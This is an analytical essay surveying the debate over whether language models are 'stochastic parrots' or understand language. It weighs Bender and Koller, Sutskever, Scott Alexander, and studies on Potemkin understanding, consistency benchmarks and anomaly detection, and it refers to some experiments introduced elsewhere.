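A year after the octopus paper, Bender returned to the subject in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), written with Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a third researcher. The paper is mainly about the risks of building ever larger language models, but it is famous for describing a language model as a system that stitches together forms from its training data "without any reference to meaning".

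Salvaggio (2026) goes through the key passage line by line. According to the passage, a language model's text has no basis in communicative intent, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

These denials need separate answers. Othello-GPT and the taxi network trained on random walks both had accurate models of a small world and used them to choose their output, so training on prediction doesn't rule out a model of the world. Salvaggio interprets the denial of a world model more narrowly, as the claim that a language model reflects how people talk about the world, not the state of the world. A small artificial world isn't a counterexample to that claim. Salvaggio finds the denial about the reader hardest to accept, because a whole industry adjusts models' text to suit an imagined reader. Whether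 a model has an intent is harder to test, because researchers disagree about what would count as one.

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that the phrase "stochastic parrot" has survived because people use it for at least seven different claims, so a critic who loses the argument over one can move to another without saying so. Four of the claims relate to understanding.

| Claim | The essay's verdict |
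|---|---|
| Models only follow statistics about which tokens come after which | False of transformers |
| Apparent reasoning is brittle and collapses in unfamiliar cases | Weaker as models improve |
| Models lack the internal operations that make up reasoning | Depends on which operations reasoning requires |
| Models can't take responsibility for claims, so they can't give reasons | Survives, but concerns social status and not ability |

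The essay rejects the first claim because transformers are not Markov chains, processes in which the next step depends only on the current state. Strictly, a model with a fixed context length is a Markov chain if the whole context counts as its state. But it can't be a table with a count for every context, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ contexts of 1,000 tokens, and Llama 3.1 405B has about 4 × 10¹¹ parameters. The word-count model that Hu, Sosa and Ullman tested was close to a literal parrot, and it couldn't distinguish between events that neural language models could tell apart.

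The 2021 paper may not have claimed that models are tables of counts. One commenter on the essay reads the paper as making the weaker claim that a base model only predicts how likely a token is in its context. That claim is true, but it describes only the model's output and not how the model computes it.

#### The 2026 restatements

Mitchell and Bender both returned to the subject of "stochastic parrots" in 2026. In her blog post, as *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* and its commenters quote it, Mitchell applies the phrase only to language models, not to larger "AI systems". She rejects the idea that models are built to replay text word for word, and says they use learned representations to "parrot smaller spans of text" that are likely to continue what came before. She presents the phrase mainly as a warning against inferring intelligence from fluent language. *Hunting Undead Stochastic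 Parrots* agrees with the warning but doubts that the 2021 paper was making that argument.

In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) makes the broader claim that language models only manipulate linguistic form. She compares today's chatbots to ELIZA, a 1966 program that used simple rules to turn a statement like "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?", though she accepts that language models are more complex. In her account, people make sense of words by working out what their author must have meant, so "we have to imagine a mind behind the text", and we do this by reflex even when no mind produced it.

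This is a good reason for caution about the pizza reply. Opus wrote that somebody might be testing whether it was "paying attention", and a reader naturally pictures someone paying attention. But the experiments on hidden states don't depend on a reader's impression, because G. and Lindsey measured probabilities when they changed a model's verdict on a prefill by replacing the stored question.

In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, Bender and Inie revive a test from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. He complained in 1976 that programmers named parts of their programs after mental abilities and then believed the names. He suggested calling a procedure "G0034" instead of "understand" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding. The surprise directions in Llama-3.1-70B pass a version of this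 test, but the claim that the model felt surprised would fail it, because that claim depends on the name. If the directions were called G0034, it would still be true that the hidden states move along them after improbable tokens, and that pushing the states that way makes the next prediction less certain.

### Predicting what produced the text

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, gave the best-known argument that training on prediction can produce understanding. In a March 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that predicting the next token well enough means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". The same month, he asked Jensen Huang of Nvidia to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot, where a model has to predict the criminal's name just before the detective reveals it on the last page.

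His argument also has three premises:

1. People and events in the world produce text.
2. Predicting the text well enough requires modelling what produced it.
3. Training makes a model predict text well.
4. So a trained model has modelled, and in that sense understood, what produced the text.

Premise 2 is persuasive because of the words "well enough". A perfect predictor would need every clue that affects the next token, and Shai and colleagues' small transformers did come to represent an ideal reader's beliefs. But real models are not perfect predictors, and shortcuts can predict quite well. Suppose a novel has ten suspects, and a model that relies only on genre conventions gives the real culprit a probability of 0.40, while a model that solves the crime gives 0.95. The surprisal of the culprit's name falls from 0.92 nats to 0.05. Averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens, the reduction is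 about 0.000009 nats per token. Training is very unlikely to teach a model to solve crimes for so small a gain, but it might if the same reasoning also helps predict legal judgments, bug reports and chess commentary.

#### From useful to understood

The argument moves from "modelling this would help prediction" to "the model understands this", and it can fail at several points on the way.

Training on prediction may not produce an ability even when that ability would improve the predictions. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models never learned to look ahead, although doing so would have solved a path-finding puzzle.

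Training may also find something other than understanding that improves prediction almost as much. The taxi networks trained on shortest routes made their predictions without an accurate map of Manhattan, and the network that predicted orbits did so without Newton's law.

Even a good model of what produced a text may not be a good model of the text's subject, because the author may be wrong. On a website that promotes false cures, a predictor has no reason to treat another false cure as an anomaly, though a doctor would. A model could represent both what the author believes and what is true, which would help it predict the angry comments under an article. But such a model can still give a false claim a high probability, so its output alone may not show whether it has learned what is true or only what the author believes.

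Lepori and colleagues' comparison of hidden states with sentence probabilities suggests that a model can have the right information and not use it where it is needed. Whether that counts as understanding depends on whether "understanding" means having an internal model or being reliably competent.

These objections don't rule out that prediction can produce understanding. If an internal model would help a language model predict text, that is a reason to look for one, but researchers still have to check whether it exists.

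### What the objective leaves open

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander argues that calling a model "just a next-token predictor" confuses its training objective with the mechanism that training creates. Human brains evolved to promote survival and reproduction, but a person working on a maths problem isn't thinking about sex, and a monk can use such a brain to take a vow of celibacy.

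Alexander's best example is a study at Anthropic of how Claude predicts line breaks. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains and compare that count with the width. Claude represents the count as a position along a twisted curve in six dimensions. A separate direction in the hidden states for each possible count would take about 100 dimensions, and a single direction for all of them would be too coarse. Claude compares the count with the width by rotating one curve relative to another. Predicting a line break is next-token prediction, but this mechanism looks nothing like a record of how often a line break follows a particular token.

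If the objective doesn't describe the mechanism, then the fact that a model learned by predicting doesn't show that it lacks understanding, nor does it show that the mechanism is a good model of the world. Beckmann and colleagues' taxi networks had the same size and objective, but one learned an accurate map and another did not. Alexander's argument is therefore in slight tension with that of Sutskever, who tries to work out from the objective what a model must contain. The two arguments are compatible if the objective limits what information a very good predictor needs but not how it represents that information.

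Alexander also argues that human brains learn mostly by predicting their next sensory input, so humans are as much "predictors" as language models. Bender distrusts such comparisons because she regards the computer as the latest in a series of technological metaphors for the nervous system, after hydraulic machinery, pianos and telephone wiring. The comparison also leaves out a relevant difference, since an animal can push an object and see what happens, while a base model can only read about somebody else pushing it. But Alexander's main point doesn't depend on the theory about brains, because the line-break study supports it independently.

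### Training on rewards

Nearly all the assistants people use have had training besides prediction, so "only a predictor" is an incomplete description of them. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) points out that the parrot label dates from when such further training was at an early stage.

*Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) uses two chess programs to explain the difference between pre-training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The first program learns from grandmasters' games and predicts the move a grandmaster would play. The second explores games by itself and picks the move most likely to win. Both output one move at a time, but it would be strange to call the second a "next-move predictor", because there is no existing move for it to predict. Similarly, pre-training makes a token more likely because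 it came next in a document, whereas reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes a token more likely because the model wrote it in an answer that earned a high reward.

The second chess program is an idealisation that has explored every possible game. A language model explores only answers that it already has some chance of writing, so what it learned from prediction still shapes what it can discover. This limited exploration may still take it well beyond its training text, and *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* says that models reason at an expert level in research mathematics.

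Rewards also change how the octopus argument applies. Bender and Koller restrict their claim to systems trained only on string prediction, and they accept that other training signals could teach some aspects of meaning. Reinforcement learning on programming problems runs the model's code and rewards the model if the tests pass. This connects the code to what it does, a connection they said the Java model lacked. By their standard, a model trained this way could learn at least part of the meaning of Java.

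Rewards don't necessarily explain how models detect anomalies. Base models already commented on planted errors in their written reasoning, and Gemma's base model had the signal for unfamiliar names that its chat version uses when it declines to answer. Rewards can also make matters worse, as in AbstentionBench, where verifiable rewards made a model less willing to abstain.

### Correct answers and consistent ones

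If understanding means reliable competence, one correct answer isn't enough to show it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) explains that an exam can test a student with a few questions because students misunderstand a subject in a limited number of familiar ways. If a model can go wrong in ways that no student would, passing the same exam is weaker evidence that it understands the subject. The paper calls this false appearance of understanding a *potemkin*, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

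In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It was then asked to fill in a missing word in a poem with that scheme, and it chose one that didn't rhyme. When asked about its choice, it correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. The researchers then measured how often each model failed to use the concepts it had defined correctly, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance. The average failure score was 0.55 for recognising examples of a concept, and 0.40 for both writing and editing them. Guessing would get half of the recognition questions right, so a score of 0.55 means the models answered about 27% of them wrong.

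These results are strong evidence against inferring competence from a good definition, but weaker evidence about understanding in general. Many students can recite a definition and then misapply it, so the argument may overstate the contrast with people. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier. In the rhyming example, GPT-4o detected the anomaly in the line it had just written, which is hard to explain if it had no grasp of rhyme at all.

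In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, which tests consistency in much newer models. The researchers built its 544 questions, which are easy for people, from ones that some model had previously got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 86%. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do without showing the worst.

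A fall this large means that the models can usually answer many of the questions they sometimes miss, which looks more like unreliable use of an ability than a missing concept. If a model with a score of 97% failed the same 3% of questions every time, requiring consistency would leave its score at 97%. If it failed at random on 3% of attempts, it would get five in a row right 0.97⁵ = 86% of the time. Real errors probably lie somewhere in between, since a close variant may be harder than the original. Someone who insists on reliability can still fairly deny that the models understand these easy questions as well as people do.

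### What each side predicts about anomalies

Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn syntax and similarity of meaning from form alone, so on their view a model could notice a grammatical error, a change of style or a sentence on the wrong topic. Their view suggests that it would have trouble noticing when familiar wording describes something that makes no sense. Sutskever's view suggests that a good enough predictor will notice the problem even then, because it has modelled the subject. Such passages are the useful ones to test, because the two views lead to different predictions about them.

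| Anomaly | If models learn only form | If models learn the subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic sentence | Noticed | Noticed | Opus noticed one |
| Impossible event in familiar words | Missed | Noticed | Probabilities often miss it; hidden states do better |
| Illegal Othello move | Often missed | Noticed | Hidden states differ, but nobody has shown that the network uses the difference |
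| Nonsense built from real technical terms | Accepted | Rejected | Clear pushback from 2% to 91%, depending on the model |
| Word inserted into the model's answer | A stock excuse | The true cause, if the model has evidence of it | Mostly excuses |

Both sides expect the same result for the pizza sentence, so the most famous case in the debate provides little evidence for either side.

The second row is the most informative. Michaelov and colleagues found a preference for a cure "discovered by the medication" over one "discovered by the guest", a very clear case of word association overriding sense. But the hidden states encode the difference between impossible and unlikely events, which we would not expect from a system that had learned only which words go together. The models seem to have learned more about possibility than their predictions show.

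Results with technical nonsense don't clearly support either view, because the scores reflect post-training as well as what the models have learned. The excuses models made for inserted words are also weaker evidence against understanding than they seem, because nobody had told those models that tampering was possible. When Lindsey's question about "bread" raised the possibility of an accident, the model's verdict did depend on its earlier hidden states.

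None of these anomalies tests reference, the link between words and things in the world, because all of them lie within text. A caption that doesn't match its photograph would be a better test. Bender and Koller proposed a similar task, asking how many dogs in a picture are jumping, which they argued no system could learn from text and unlabelled photos without any link between the two. Many current models have trained on images together with text, so the original argument doesn't apply to them. They also seem to be weakest at visual tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with those questions than with text.
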